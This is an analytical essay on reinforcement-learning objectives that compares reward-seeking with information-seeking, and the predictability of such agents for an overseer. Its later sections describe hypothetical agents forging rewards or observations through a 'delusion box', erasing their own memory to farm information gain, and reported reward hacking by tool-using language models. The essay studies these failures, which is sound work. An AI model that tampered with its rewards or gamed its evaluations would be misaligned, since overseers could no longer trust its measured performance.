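The formal results don't establish whether a person's actual goals meet the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that under the reward hypothesis, one can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. Someone who thinks that no amount of profit can be weighed against understanding the universe would reject the completeness or continuity condition, and therefore the hypothesis, whatever learning algorithm is used.

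### Evidence and divergence objectives

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, try to get reward-seeking and information-seeking out of one formula. They describe a goal as a desire distribution $\tilde p(o)$, which gives the probability of each future observation $o$ in the future the agent wants. The agent also has a prediction $p(o \mid a)$ of what it will observe if it takes actions $a$. It can use the two distributions in either of these ways:

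$$\text{Evidence objective:}\quad \max_a\; \mathbb{E}_{p(o\mid a)}\left[\ln \tilde p(o)\right]$$

$$\text{Divergence objective:}\quad \min_a\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p(o\mid a)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)\right]$$

An agent with an evidence objective aims for the observations it desires most, while an agent with a divergence objective tries to match its predicted distribution of observations to its desired one. Suppose an agent can turn a lamp red or green, and its desired distribution is 90 per cent red and 10 per cent green. It always chooses red under the evidence objective, but only 90 per cent of the time under the divergence objective.

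Millidge and colleagues connect this with probability matching, which psychologists have often observed. If one option pays off 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, people often choose the worse option about one time in ten, although they would earn more by never choosing it. A divergence objective can produce this pattern, but only if the desire distribution has the same proportions as the payoffs. The formula does not explain why it would.

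The relation between the two objectives takes one line of algebra:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p(o\mid a)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p(o\mid a)}\left[\ln \tilde p(o)\right] + H\left[p(o\mid a)\right]$$

Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the evidence objective plus the entropy of future observations. That entropy includes expected information gain, so the agent has an incentive to seek information without a term added by hand for that purpose.

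The divergence objective is still a weighted sum of reward and entropy, however. To turn an ordinary reward $r(o)$ into a desire distribution, a designer can make $\tilde p(o)$ proportional to $e^{r(o)/\lambda}$. Multiplying the formula by $\lambda$ then gives expected reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy, apart from a constant. The designer therefore sets the weight on entropy by choosing how sharply the desire distribution peaks. The objective also gives noise the same weight as information gain. If the desire distribution is flat, the agent maximizes only entropy.

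An objective can be a single quantity to minimise and still not be expressible as a single reward. Suppose an agent's divergence objective is to see red and green equally often. The agent is indifferent between a lamp that is always red and one that is always green, but it strictly prefers a coin toss between them. An agent that maximises expected reward can never strictly prefer a coin toss between two equally good results, so the divergence objective violates Bowling and colleagues' independence condition.

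Millidge and colleagues go further and claim, too strongly, that evidence objectives in effect require an agent to minimise information gain. Their formula has the agent choose a sequence of actions in advance, so it cannot respond to what it learns. An agent that can adjust its later actions may well explore under an evidence objective, just as the reward maximiser pulls lever B.

### Why behaviour does not reveal the structure

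Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents on reward alone, with no bonus for novelty or information, to see whether they would still explore. They adapted a three-billion-parameter language model to estimate the value of each available action and trained it on data from random play.

One task had three levers, each with its own fixed chance of giving a reward. After every episode, the levers had a $1/n$ chance of changing, so each set lasted $n$ episodes on average. Another task was a small grid with holes to avoid and a goal that gave more reward the sooner the agent reached it. The researchers scaled the scores so that random play got 0 and an agent that already knew the right answer got 1. They varied how long each task lasted and how much of its past the agent could see, measured in tokens, the units of text or data that a language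 model processes.

| Average episodes per task | Memory in tokens | Levers | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| 30 | 256 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

With only 32 tokens of memory, the agent's score on the lever task fell to −0.05. In the longest version of the task, the agent scored 0.70, higher than two standard methods with exploration built in. Thompson sampling, which draws an estimate of each lever's reward from its current beliefs and pulls the lever with the highest estimate, scored 0.61. A method that usually picks the lever with the highest estimated reward but sometimes picks at random scored 0.50.

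These results fit the theory of instrumental value, since an agent can use information only while the task lasts and only if it remembers what it learned. But Rentschler and Roberts measured exploration mainly by the reward it brought, which makes the memory result hard to interpret, because an agent that explored a lot and then forgot everything would also score badly. They also recorded where the agent went in one grid. It visited a wider range of squares early on and later concentrated on routes to the goal. In some runs the agent never found the goal, and in others it found the goal by luck and stopped looking.

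Rentschler and Roberts also trained the agent to ignore all reward beyond the current episode, so information useful only in later episodes had no value in its objective. Surprisingly, it still explored the levers about as well as before, though its score on the grid fell from 0.67 to 0.41. They suggest that the model's value estimates vary in a seemingly random way when it has little evidence, so that it imitates Thompson sampling by accident, but they have not proved this. If they are right, an agent can explore without a separate information objective and without placing any instrumental value on information.

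A lever like C makes a better test, because a reward maximiser with accurate beliefs would never give up reward to see the coin. The test can still mislead, because an agent trained where information nearly always led to more reward might pull C out of habit.

People want information that they cannot use. In one experiment, 257 participants saw two lotteries at a time, knowing that they would receive a prize from each. They could reveal one of the two prizes immediately, but their choice had no effect on what they won. All but 14 showed a consistent preference. Most tended to choose the lottery with the higher average prize, and many also favoured the one with the wider spread. When a smaller group had to give up winnings to see a prize, the median price was about 27 points, with 500 points worth a dollar.

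Information gain does not explain these preferences, because each lottery had five equally likely prizes and revealing the prize from either one gave about 2.3 bits of information. Most likely, people wanted to know the range of their total winnings more precisely and also enjoyed looking forward to a large prize. If that enjoyment counts as part of the reward, even curiosity about a prize that nobody can change may partly serve the reward objective rather than a separate one.

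## Whether the split makes behaviour more predictable

An observer may be able to predict a learning agent's next action, tell whether it is exploring or exploiting, or identify its ultimate goal without being able to do the other two. Anyone can see that a chess program is trying to win, but few people can guess its next move. A visitor can easily predict what a clerk copying figures from one ledger to another will do next, but may not know what the figures are for. If a colleague tries a new restaurant every Friday, her friends know when she will explore but not which restaurant she will choose.

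Peterson and Verstynen make the most detailed case for predictability. They offer their switching rule as a theory of animal behaviour, not as a design for safer machines, and the January 2022 version is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. No published experiment seems to test the proposal by name, but several later studies are relevant to its predictions, and some of its problems can be identified without an experiment.

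### Memory, boredom and the switching rule

Peterson and Verstynen treat memory as a list of numbers, such as the strengths of an animal's synapses. Learning changes these numbers after each observation. The value of the observation, $E$, depends only on that change, and has to satisfy four axioms:

1. Memory: $E$ varies continuously with the change in memory. An observation that leaves memory as it was is worth nothing.
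2. Specificity: $E$ is at its minimum when every number in memory changes by the same amount.
3. Scholarship: $E$ is never negative, even if what the agent learned later does it harm.
4. Equilibrium: if the agent keeps making the same observation, $E$ falls below a threshold $\eta$ in a finite time.

The axioms do not specify how the animal learns. In principle, a researcher could measure an observation's value by recording how the animal's memory changed, without decoding what the memory meant.

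The specificity axiom is meant to favour precise lessons over vague ones, but its literal wording conflicts with information gain, the measure Peterson and Verstynen use in most of their simulations. Suppose an agent stores its beliefs about lever B as two probabilities. When the first pull reveals which kind of lever B is, both probabilities change by 0.5, so the axiom gives the pull the lowest possible value, even though its information gain is one bit. *A way around the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, their earlier conference paper (2019), had a different specificity axiom and claimed that $E$ reduces to information gain whenever memory is a probability distribution.

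The threshold $\eta$ represents boredom. The agent stops exploring an observation once its value is $\eta$ or less, which should keep the agent from wasting time on noise and trivia.

Peterson and Verstynen then make two conjectures. One is that collecting information and collecting reward are equally important for survival. The other is that curiosity is enough to solve any exploration problem in which learning is possible. They therefore credit the agent at each step with its information value or its reward, whichever is larger, and look for the policy that maximises the expected total:

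$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \max(E_t, R_t)\right]$$

The agent has one policy for collecting information and another for collecting reward. Under the full version of the rule, it estimates how much each policy would collect from now on and follows the one with the larger total.

This rule, which Peterson and Verstynen call optimal, can miss the best plan by their own measure. For example, an agent might face three corridors, each with two rooms and no way back. The reward corridor has 3 units of reward in its first room and nothing in its second. The information corridor has 3 units of information in its first room and nothing in its second. The mixed corridor has 2 units of reward followed by 2 units of information, for a total of 4. The reward-seeking policy would choose the reward corridor and the information-seeking policy would choose the information corridor, so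 the agent gets 3 whichever policy is in control.

Animals rarely know such totals in advance, so Peterson and Verstynen simplify the rule to depend only on the last payout:

$$\text{policy at step } t = \begin{cases} \text{seek reward} & \text{if } R_{t-1} \ge E_{t-1} - \eta \\ \text{explore} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They describe this as a new kind of win-stay, lose-switch, an old rule in psychology in which a player repeats a choice that won and switches after one that lost.

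Peterson and Verstynen's claims for the rule have become more modest over time. Their proof in the conference paper assumed infinite time and rewards that were always 0 or 1 and never certain. They noted that if rewards could be certain, the reward-seeking policy could keep control forever and the agent would never explore. In a preprint posted under the same title in November 2019, they claimed to prove that the competition between the two policies has a "no regret solution", where regret means the reward an agent loses by exploring. In the 2022 version, they claim only that regret is bounded if the environment doesn't change.

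### What the simulations tested

The simulations measured how much reward or information an agent collected. They did not measure how well anyone could predict it.

Peterson and Verstynen tested their deterministic explorer on a task with no reward. The agent had four choices, each of which showed it one of two colours, and it could learn something from only one of them. Across 100 simulations, the deterministic explorer gained more information in fewer steps than a slightly randomised version of itself, as expected if random actions only waste steps.

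They then compared eight agents on tasks with rewards:

| Task | Number of choices | Chance of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4 | 80% for the best choice, 20% for the others |
| Sparse | 10 | 2% for the best choice, 1% for the others |
| Deceptive | 10 | 60% for the best choice, 40% for the others, but the best choice looks worse for about the first 20 turns |
| Large | 121 | 80% for the best choice, with a complicated pattern among the rest |
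| Changed | 121 | As in the large task, until the best choice becomes the worst |

One rival agent chose at random and one sought only reward. The others added a bonus to the reward, for example for novelty, information or rarely tried choices. The switching agent collected about as much reward as the best rivals, and sometimes a little more. It had a large advantage only in the deceptive task, where the other agents did little better than chance, probably because a reward seeker gives up on a choice whose rewards are falling, while an information seeker keeps trying it as long as there is something to learn.

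The foraging task took place on a grid with 20 hidden targets, each giving off a noisy scent. Peterson and Verstynen compared their switching agent with one that added an information bonus to reward, one that followed the scent and one that wandered at random. The switching and bonus agents both learned to collect the maximum reward of 200 per run, and the switching agent did so sooner.

A test of robustness seems to be the result most relevant to predictability. Peterson and Verstynen reran the choice tasks with 1,000 random settings of each agent's parameters, and their switching agent collected much more total reward than the others. But the parameter ranges differed greatly between agents. The switching agent's boredom threshold was never above 0.01, so in tasks with rewards of 0 or 1 it could hardly affect the switching rule. Most of the other agents had a parameter for how randomly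 they chose, which ranged from 0.001 to 1,000, and some of those values would make an agent act almost at random. The test therefore shows that the switching agent is robust to changes in its settings within a range where those changes have little effect.

A larger gap is that the simulations can't show how much reward the agent would give up to learn something useless, because none of the reward tasks included anything like lever C. The agent's memory was also mostly a table of how often each action had led to each reward, so it sought information about reward.

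### An argument from three predictions

Peterson and Verstynen make three predictions about animals:

- The presence of a reward does not change how an animal explores.
- Search is deterministic, so an observer could predict exploratory choices exactly.
- Exploring and exploiting occur in distinct periods, so a statistical model of the animal's choices should find two hidden states, one for each.

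The predictions come with conditions. For example, noise in the nervous system must not be strong enough to dominate behaviour.

An overseer could argue for separating exploration from reward because it may make agents easier to predict. If exploration doesn't depend on reward, the overseer can predict it without knowing what the agent finds rewarding. If exploration is deterministic, the same memory always leads to the same choice. If the agent explores and seeks reward in distinct periods, its recent behaviour shows which policy is in control. The overseer can then work out what that policy will do next.

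All three premises are open to question, and even if they hold, the last step requires the overseer to know a great deal about the agent's memory.

### Exploring with and without a reward

Peterson and Verstynen say that exploration changed in a maze experiment when there was food at the end, but the published study reports something close to the opposite. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let 20 mice freely enter and leave a branching maze with 64 dead ends for seven hours. Ten were thirsty and could get water at one dead end. The others had water in their home cage and none in the maze.

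The researchers measured efficiency by how many dead-end visits a mouse needed to see half of the dead ends. A perfect explorer would score 1 and a random walker 0.23. The thirsty mice averaged 0.385 and the others 0.384, and the two groups behaved almost identically at junctions. This supports the first prediction better than Peterson and Verstynen realised.

The reward did affect how much the mice explored. Thirsty mice spent 84 per cent of their time in the maze exploring, compared with 95 per cent for the others. Rosenberg and colleagues also counted everything except direct runs to the water or the exit as exploration, so their definition may have excluded some of the reward's influence on the mice's routes from the comparison.

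The effect on the amount of exploration is stronger in people. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked participants to search a network of images for a prize, five times in a row. The 57 participants in the analysis knew there were prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the layout made it nearly certain that each person would find only one of them. Those who found the 2-franc prize spent longer searching in later rounds than those who found the 4-franc prize.

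Strictly speaking, this is compatible with the prediction, which is about how an animal explores, not how long. It is harder to reconcile with the simplified switching rule. Every reward on the way to a prize is zero, so an agent using that rule explores whenever its last information value was above $\eta$, whatever the prize at the end. The full rule fits better, because a bigger prize makes the reward-seeking policy more valuable. Either way, to predict how long these people would explore, an observer had to know which rewards they had found and which they still hoped for.

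### Deterministic agents that look random

Determinism doesn't come from splitting the goals. The reward maximiser on the three-lever machine never acts at random when it has two pulls.

An agent with separate objectives can still act randomly. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) describes a simulated maze agent with separate exploratory and reward-driven modes. While exploring, the agent draws its actions at random from a policy based on expected information gain. At each exploratory step it has a fixed probability of switching to the reward-driven mode, where it stays until it reaches the reward. After that, it has to explore for seven steps. Even someone who knew everything about this agent could predict only the probabilities of its next exploratory move.

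Even when an agent is deterministic, an observer has to know what is in its memory to predict what it will do. Peterson and Verstynen give a useful example, though they use it to make a different point. Bob has a phone conversation with Alice and then the same conversation with Tom. He may learn more from one call than the other, and so value it more, because his history with each person is different. Someone listening in wouldn't know how much Bob had learned from either call, and so couldn't tell whether he would want to hear more.

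The designer of an artificial agent is better placed to predict its behaviour, since she can copy its memory and run the copy. But this works for any deterministic program, including a reward maximiser, and it only shows how the agent will respond to observations the designer can supply.

An observer's limited knowledge of the environment makes prediction harder for an information seeker than for most agents. An agent that expects to gain one bit must be looking at something with at least one bit of uncertainty. If its later actions depend on what it sees, an observer who knows no more than the agent can predict where it will look but not what it will do afterwards. An overseer who already knows what the agent will find, for example because she built the maze it is exploring, can do better. The agent is hardest to predict when it is learning something nobody knows yet, which is also when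 its curiosity would be most useful.

In the mouse maze, exploitation was easier to predict than exploration. Once a mouse began a direct run to the water or the exit, its path was fully predictable. An exploring mouse at a junction had three options, which would amount to 1.585 bits of uncertainty if all were equally likely. The best models that Rosenberg and colleagues fitted to the animals' past movements left 1.237 bits, removing only about a fifth of the uncertainty. These models relied mainly on the last four or so locations, so a mouse following a strict rule based on a longer memory could still look this random.

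Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, devised a test for hidden rules of this kind in people. Participants made four set plays on two slot machines and then had either one or six free choices. Several minutes later, they faced a game with the same set plays and results, without being told it was a repeat. If their first free choice depended only on what they had just seen, it should have been the same both times.

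Wang and Wilson estimate that what participants saw in the game accounted for about 14 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variability in their choices, with a plausible range from 5 to 29 per cent. They treat this as a lower bound, partly because their method underestimated the deterministic part in tests on simulated data. Up to 86 per cent could be random, or it could come from things the study didn't measure, such as where people looked or what they remembered from earlier games. The experiment therefore doesn't refute deterministic search, but it does show how little an observer can predict from the visible situation alone. People also became less consistent when they had six choices left, which is when exploring was worth more.

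Another experiment gives more support to the form of the switching rule than to its strictness. In *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026) had 258 people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards whose chances of reward drifted over time. Participants repeated their choice after 93 per cent of wins but switched after only 39 per cent of losses, and nobody followed win-stay, lose-switch every time. However, most participants largely ignored the value of the other deck. A model that compares the current deck with a fixed threshold predicted their choices better than one that compares the two decks. Peterson and Verstynen's simplified rule also compares the latest reward with a threshold, but their threshold changes with the information the agent has just gained.

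### Telling exploring from exploiting

An observer who can't predict the agent's next action may still be able to tell which mode it is in. Researchers often do this with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each choice depends on an unseen state and estimates that state from the sequence of choices.

*Sex differences in learning from exploration* compared three such models of animals choosing between uncertain rewards. The simplest fitted best, and the choices it labelled exploratory were unrelated to how rewarding the options were, as expected if exploration is a separate mode. But all three models assumed that animals either explore or exploit, so the comparison couldn't show that two is the right number of modes. One of the worse-fitting models let the outcome of a choice influence the switch between modes, which is a central feature of Peterson and Verstynen's rule.

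Exploration may also have outward signs. *Pupil size predicts exploration through critical slowing in prefrontal dynamics* used the same kind of model to label 21,793 choices by two monkeys, and linked the exploratory ones to pupil size.

The designer of an artificial agent with two policies can log which policy is in control, so there is no need to infer this from its behaviour. This is probably the best argument for the split as an aid to oversight. The log shows when the agent is seeking information for its own sake, but a reward-seeking policy may also explore if it expects information to lead to more reward. So an overseer who takes "exploiting" in the log to mean that the agent isn't trying anything new could be badly wrong.

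The periods may not be very distinct either. For example, the noisy version of lever B returns 1 or 0, and the first pull yields 0.53 bits whatever the result. With $\eta$ at 0.01, the highest value in the simulations, an agent that by chance gets 1 switches to seeking reward, while an agent that gets 0 keeps exploring, even though both have learned the same amount. A run of mixed results can switch an agent back and forth between modes until pulls yield no more information than $\eta$.

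### Units, ties and boredom

An observer also needs to know details of the rule that have nothing to do with the environment, such as the unit of information, which matters in any larger-of-two rule. With $\eta$ at 0 and a last reward of 0.5, the agent explores after a gain of 0.6 bits but exploits if the programmer writes the same gain as 0.416 nats. Adjusting $\eta$ can't correct this in general, because $\eta$ subtracts a fixed amount while a change of units multiplies every gain.

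On the three-lever machine the effect can be permanent. Suppose the agent explores by pulling B first, and B pays 0.9. Measured in bits, the gain of 1 is larger than the reward, so the agent keeps exploring and pulls C to see the coin. Measured in nats, the gain is only 0.69, which is smaller than the reward, so the agent goes back to B, where it learns nothing more, and never sees the coin.

But B and C offer the same amount of information at the start, so an arbitrary tie-break decides which comes first, and that can decide whether the agent ever learns a particular fact. If the agent starts with C, it sees the coin in either unit. In their conference paper, Peterson and Verstynen warned that tie-breaking and the starting value of $E$ can strongly affect an agent's short-term behaviour.

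Peterson and Verstynen say they cannot yet derive a useful value of $\eta$ from a description of the learning problem, and call this an important next step. They also predict that animals actively tune their own boredom, citing experiments in which changing what people expected to learn changed how bored they said they were. If they are right, $\eta$ is hidden and changes over time, so an observer would have to track it to predict behaviour.

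They anticipate the objection that two objectives are less parsimonious than one. They reply that the extra complexity is justified if it makes the explore–exploit problem solvable, helps the agent cope with badly tuned settings and gives it a model of the world for later planning. They admit that they have replaced an unsolvable problem with a related, solvable one, which may count as cheating, and say that the approach must ultimately be judged by its usefulness.

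That is a reasonable standard for a scientific theory, but an observer trying to predict the agent's behaviour has different needs. Under the simplified rule, the observer can predict which mode the agent will enter without knowing how far ahead it plans, but must know its memory, its measure of information, the units, the boredom threshold and the tie-break. Rentschler and Roberts found that an agent trained on reward alone can explore quite well, so the extra objective isn't always necessary.

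### What the agent is after

To predict what an agent with two goals will pursue in a new situation, an observer has to know how it trades one goal against the other. Peterson and Verstynen's view of information as a kind of reward makes this harder.

In the 2019 paper, Peterson and Verstynen argued that information is not a reward. They pointed out that a student who shares an idea still has all of it, unlike a rat that shares a potato chip. They added that information loses value as the agent learns, whereas a reward's value stays constant. By 2022 they accepted that information is a reward if "reward" means anything that motivates behaviour, but maintained that the two are not interchangeable.

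The potato chip example doesn't establish much. Points in a video game are a standard reward in machine learning, and they can be shared without being divided. Rewards can also lose value, since an animal eventually gets full, and the appendix to the 2019 paper includes a suggestion to let rewards lose value with repeated exposure. A bigger problem is that an agent using the switching rule behaves as if one unit of food and one unit of ideas were worth the same, however much the two differ.

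The word "curious" can also mislead an observer about what information the agent seeks. Since $E$ depends only on how memory changes, a convincing falsehood can be worth as much as a fact. Peterson and Verstynen accept this consequence and think it describes people well, since people readily seek out fiction and conspiracy theories. An overseer who had read the agent's code and knew that it maximised learning could still wrongly expect it to look for the truth.

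Researchers can try to infer the balance between the goals from behaviour. *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* notes that animals often keep choosing the less rewarding of two options even after they have learned which is better. It models them as agents balancing reward against curiosity. But the model agent also believes that the chances of reward may drift, so checking the worse option now and then can lead to more reward later. The same choice might therefore reflect curiosity, caution about reward or error, and an observer's interpretation depends on the model she fits.

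A well-chosen environment can sometimes distinguish between the objectives an agent may be pursuing. Modirshanechi and colleagues included a region of 50 images in which most actions led to another image at random. Of agents that seek novelty, surprise or information gain, only the last eventually loses interest in these images. Without the region, all three objectives would have helped participants avoid the traps and find a prize.

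The people who had found the 2-franc prize kept returning to that region, and their searches got no shorter from the second round to the fifth. Participants in all three groups could redraw much of the network afterwards, so they were not simply lost. A model that sought novelty reproduced their behaviour well. Some participants who already had the 4-franc prize, and so had no money to gain by looking further, still spent time among the random images.

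## Misspecified goals: what the split protects and what it exposes

An agent may find it harder to cheat on a separate information objective than on reward, even if that objective makes the agent no easier to predict. Designers often reward something slightly different from what they want, which researchers call objective misspecification. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau point out that a designer who wants a robot to explore can't just reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, because it will soon learn to go round in circles.

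That robot still has to drive, but a more capable one might tamper with its sensors so that they indicate success whatever it does. Ring and Orseau argue that several kinds of agent would do this if they could, but that an agent that seeks only knowledge would not.

### The delusion box

The delusion box is a hypothetical device that sits between an agent and the world and lets the agent control what it observes. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The world responds to the action, the box runs the program on that response, and the agent sees only the result. Until the agent changes the program, the box passes each response through unaltered.

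Ring and Orseau give this box to four idealised agents, all modelled on AIXI. The agents differ only in what they value and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation, from 0 to 1 | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Writes those observations itself |
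| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Writes a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible | Does not use it consistently |

The reward seeker's choice depends on the probability $p$ that it gives to the box's existence. If it uses the box, it can expect at least $p$ per step. If its honest average is $\bar r$, leaving the box alone brings at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, since no reward can be higher than 1 even in a world without a box. Using the box is certainly better when

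$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that averages 0.5 honestly would therefore use the box by the time it was two thirds sure that the box existed.

Each step of delay halves the value of success for the goal seeker. If three forged observations are enough to show success and the honest route takes five steps, the agent needs a little over 25 per cent confidence in the box to prefer it.

The prediction seeker makes fewer mistakes learning that its world contains a box than learning exactly which world it is in. Once it assigns the box a probability above one half, it uses the box to give itself predictable observations and stops observing the world, where it might make more mistakes.

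The knowledge seeker has the opposite incentive. Many possible worlds contain a delusion box, and the agent can't learn which of them is real from observations it writes with the box. It can learn this only from observations of the outside world, so if it covered them up, it would lose the information it values.

Ring and Orseau present these four results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems. The arguments about reward and goals come close to proofs if we assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists. The result about knowledge is weaker because it concerns an agent that already knows exactly what its actions will lead to but still gets credit for ruling out hypotheses. Ring and Orseau only expect a learning agent to behave similarly. The word "consistently" also leaves room for occasional use of the box, for example to find out what it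 does.

### Why an agent cannot surprise itself

Orseau explained the difference to Muehlhauser by saying that an agent cannot put new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would put there.

The formula for information gain gives the same answer. Suppose the agent programs the box to show heads when it pulls lever C. It will then see heads whichever way the real coin lies, so the observation has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses. Bayes' rule leaves the agent's beliefs where they were, and the gain is

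$$IG = \sum_h P(h)\log_2\frac{P(h)}{P(h)} = 0$$

A reward of 1, by contrast, is worth just as much to a reward maximiser if the agent wrote it.

Orseau added that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this protection, though he wasn't completely sure. Hibbard (2012) had already described what looks like another such goal in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Hibbard had reservations about knowledge seekers because their goals and ways of weighting the future are very specialised, while designers need a way to prevent self-deception in agents built for many purposes.

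Hibbard's solution is to define the goal in terms of the agent's learned model of the world instead of its observations. In one of his examples, a switch that the agent can observe keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores a point each time it guesses the next position correctly. If it watches the switch, it can be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875 points per step. If it overwrites its observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. It therefore doesn't overwrite them, even though it values knowledge only as a means of guessing correctly.

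Hibbard works through two examples but doesn't give a general proof. The designer also has to describe the switch well enough for the agent to find it in a model it hasn't learned yet, and a person's health or a company's reputation would be much harder to describe. Still, the examples show that an agent can have a reason not to deceive itself without a separate information objective.

A goal can be the wrong one even if the agent cannot fake achieving it. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence because it behaves as its designers intended, but this means only that it seeks knowledge. If someone built one to clean a kitchen, it would learn about the dirt but have no goal of removing it.

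### Forgeries that do work

Orseau's reason holds only if the agent knows what the box will show. He conceded to Muehlhauser that his 2011 agent's attraction to noise could well be called self-delusion. An agent that seeks surprise or the entropy of its observations could delude itself in the same way with any box containing a source of randomness. Novelty is even easier to fake, because an agent that measures it by counting visits treats an unfamiliar picture as new even if it drew the picture itself. Information gain avoids both problems.

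An agent with limited computing power can also surprise itself by writing a program whose output it can't predict. Ring and Orseau's agents have unlimited computing power, so they never learn anything by running a program. A real agent could have the box display the digits of the square root of 2, and each new digit would give it information. The digits would be correct, so whether this is cheating depends on what the designer wanted the information to be about.

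Trained agents may be even more exposed. In many of them, one neural network chooses the actions while another makes the predictions that determine the information bonus. If the first network wrote something that the second had never seen, the second could fail to predict it and then learn from it. Orseau's argument assumes that the agent has information about what it wrote, but here the network that determines the bonus would lack that information. This is an inference from how the systems work, not an experimental result.

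An agent that uses Peterson and Verstynen's measure can gain as much from fictions as from facts. Whether it would also gain from fictions it made up depends on what its memory records. It gains nothing from rereading a story it has already memorised. But in most of their simulations, the memory was a table of actions and rewards. Such a table does not record what the agent forges, so a forged reward would change it exactly as a real one would.

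An agent could get round one of their axioms by alternating between two forgeries. The axiom seems to limit the damage because it requires that an agent eventually learn almost nothing from repeating the same observation. Suppose the agent's memory holds one number, the estimated chance that a lever pays, and each result moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards 1 or 0. If the box always shows a payment, the estimate settles at 1, as the axiom requires. If the box alternates between showing a payment and showing none, the estimate ends up swinging between about 0.44 and 0.56. These swings never stop, and each yields about 0.036 bits, more than three times the highest boredom threshold in the simulations.

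A memory that kept a full count of past results would resist this, because each new result would change it less than the one before. The agent could invent new levers instead.

### Learning the same fact again

The swinging estimate keeps producing information because the memory keeps losing what it held. An agent that could erase its own memory could produce information this way more efficiently. No published work seems to examine an agent that forgets on purpose, so this argument rests on the definitions.

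Suppose the three-lever machine also has a button that erases what the agent knows about the coin behind lever C. The agent can pull C to gain one bit, press the button, and pull C again to gain another. By repeating this, it can gain half a bit per turn forever, although there was only ever one bit to learn. (The rule that an agent cannot learn more in total than the entropy of its initial beliefs assumes that it doesn't forget.) It would prefer this to learning anything new that took more than two turns per bit. Boredom would not stop it, because each pull after an erasure gains a full bit.

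The agent fakes nothing here. Each time, it really does learn a true fact that it did not know, so Orseau's argument doesn't apply.

A carelessly written objective could credit the agent for forgetting, because information gain measures how far beliefs have moved and forgetting also moves them. If the agent's confidence falls from 99 to 50 per cent, the divergence of the new beliefs from the old is about 2.33 bits. Going back up to 99 per cent gives only 0.92 bits. The designer therefore has to count only changes caused by observations.

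That still leaves the reward for relearning. One remedy is to compare the agent's final beliefs with the ones it started with, instead of adding up the gain from every step. Ten rounds of looking and erasing then earn one bit in total, and only if the agent finishes with a look. Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker works in a similar way. It values how improbable its whole history will be at a fixed distance in the future, and a second look at the same coin doesn't make that history any less probable. It therefore has no reason to press the button, provided that it judges its plans by its whole history and not by what it will remember.

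Peterson and Verstynen's theory has no such protection. Their proof that an agent can plan for information value even relies on a forgetting function that exactly undoes the last observation. They use the function as a mathematical device, but an agent that could use it as an action would have the erase button.

An agent may also lose memories without choosing to. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring prove that an environment can repeatedly rewrite an agent's record of its past without the agent noticing. For example, it might let the record grow by ten entries, delete the latest five, change the last remaining observation and carry on. The agent finds nothing wrong because every action left in the record is one it would have chosen. This works on a knowledge seeker as well as on any other agent.

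An agent with a reliable clock can check that its record has one entry for every step. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment could still deceive a reward seeker or a prediction seeker without limit, because their behaviour becomes predictable in some environments, which lets a forger invent a convincing past. They argue that it could deceive a knowledge seeker only a finite number of times, because nobody can keep predicting what a knowledge seeker will do. They don't prove this, and they admit that some systematic way of rewriting the record might still work.

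If they are right, a knowledge seeker's memory is safer for the same reason that its behaviour is harder for an overseer to predict. But these results concern whether an agent can detect tampering, and an agent that gains from forgetting has no reason to look for tampering.

### The reward half of an agent with both goals

An information objective does not stop an agent from forging its reward. Ring and Orseau note that their reward-seeking agent can keep its view of the world while using the delusion box, by changing only the reward in each observation. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of reward and information could do the same, getting the highest possible reward while still receiving real information. It would lose something by forging only if its information objective included learning what its true reward would have been.

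The other ways of combining the two goals are also vulnerable to forged rewards. Under Peterson and Verstynen's simplified switching rule, a forged reward of 1 gives control to the reward-seeking policy unless the last information gain was more than about one bit. That policy would go on forging, so the agent might never explore again. If the designer instead tells the agent to gain as much information as possible while earning a minimum reward, the agent can forge the minimum and spend all its time exploring. The minimum would then no longer keep the agent doing useful work, which is presumably why the designer set it.

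Real systems rarely have anything like a delusion box, but they do find ways to get high rewards by exploiting weaknesses in how their work is evaluated, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites several outside evaluations from 2025 that found it, or something like it, in language models with access to tools. These include an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one of chess-playing models by Palisade Research.

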